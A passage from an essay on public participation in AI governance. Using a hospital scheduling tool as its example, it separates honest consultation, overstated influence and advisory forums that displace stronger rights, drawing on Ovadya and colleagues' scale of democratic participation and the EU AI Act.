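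Himmelreich's argument works best for public agencies, since voters already have some control over them. Nobody elects the managers who choose a private hospital's scheduling tool or the executives who decide how a chatbot behaves. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI companies also operate across borders and often act before governments can respond. Parliaments can still give people rights inside private organisations, though, as Germany's did when it gave works councils their powers. Himmelreich could fairly count those councils as a success for ordinary democracy.

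### Three cases behind one word

Critics who accuse a hospital of manufacturing consent for an AI tool may mean quite different things. The hospital might say it won't replace the tool, ask nurses what worries them, consider their answers and end up changing nothing. It might put up posters saying that nurses' ideas shaped the tool when they did not. Or it might offer nurses an advisory panel so that they will drop their demand for a binding agreement on working hours.

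| Objection | Honest, but changes nothing | Overstates its influence | Heads off a stronger right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree because of a false belief | No | Yes | Only if the hospital hides what the panel can't do |
| Faults go unreported | Possible | Likely, if nurses think someone has fixed them | Possible, and the panel can't insist on repairs |
| A weak forum replaces a stronger one | Not usually | Possible, if nurses think they already have a say | Yes |
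| People work without a fair return | If the hospital doesn't pay them | Yes, since it also misled them about what their time would achieve | If they give up more than they get |

The honest consultation comes out best, but it still depends on the developer choosing to listen. Maas and Moreno Inglés compare such a developer to a benevolent dictator, who may treat people well today but doesn't guarantee that this will continue. The comparison is harsh on a hospital whose nurses can find another job, but fairer for a benefits office whose claimants can't go elsewhere. The lack of a guarantee is a reason to give people rights, but not a reason to stop consulting them in the meantime. Maas and Moreno Inglés suggest a legal requirement to include an independent person who advises on whom to involve and checks what developers do with the answers. Participants could then contest how developers had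 used their input. The passages they quote from the EU's AI Act say only that companies should or could involve stakeholders where relevant or appropriate.

Overstating influence is the easiest of the three to avoid, because the organiser only has to describe its process accurately. Ovadya and colleagues provide a scale for this, partly to expose organisations that claim to be more democratic than they are. At the lowest level above no participation, the public gives advice that the organisation interprets as it likes. At the next, the public's decision takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it under rules it set beforehand. Above that, the decision is binding. They place Anthropic's public constitution and Meta's forums at the advisory level. Anthropic could have reached the next level by fixing its criteria for accepting or rejecting the public's principles in advance.

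The third case is harder to judge because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Ovadya and colleagues tell companies that democratic processes cost much less than reacting to regulation, being broken up under competition law or losing the public's trust. A company that gave the public binding power might deserve lighter regulation, but one that held an advisory forum and then told legislators no law was needed would be using the forum to keep its power. Ovadya and colleagues do not recommend this, and they call government action crucial.

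The clearest warning sign is an organiser offering a forum in place of a right people are already asking for, as the Hollywood studios did when writers demanded limits on AI and were offered annual meetings instead. If the nurses have no union and nobody is proposing a law, an advisory panel probably doesn't displace anything. It might help them bargain later, because its members would learn how the tool works and get to know colleagues with the same complaints. The American ban on employer-run committees can therefore rule out a committee that would have done some good in a workplace where nobody was going to form a union.
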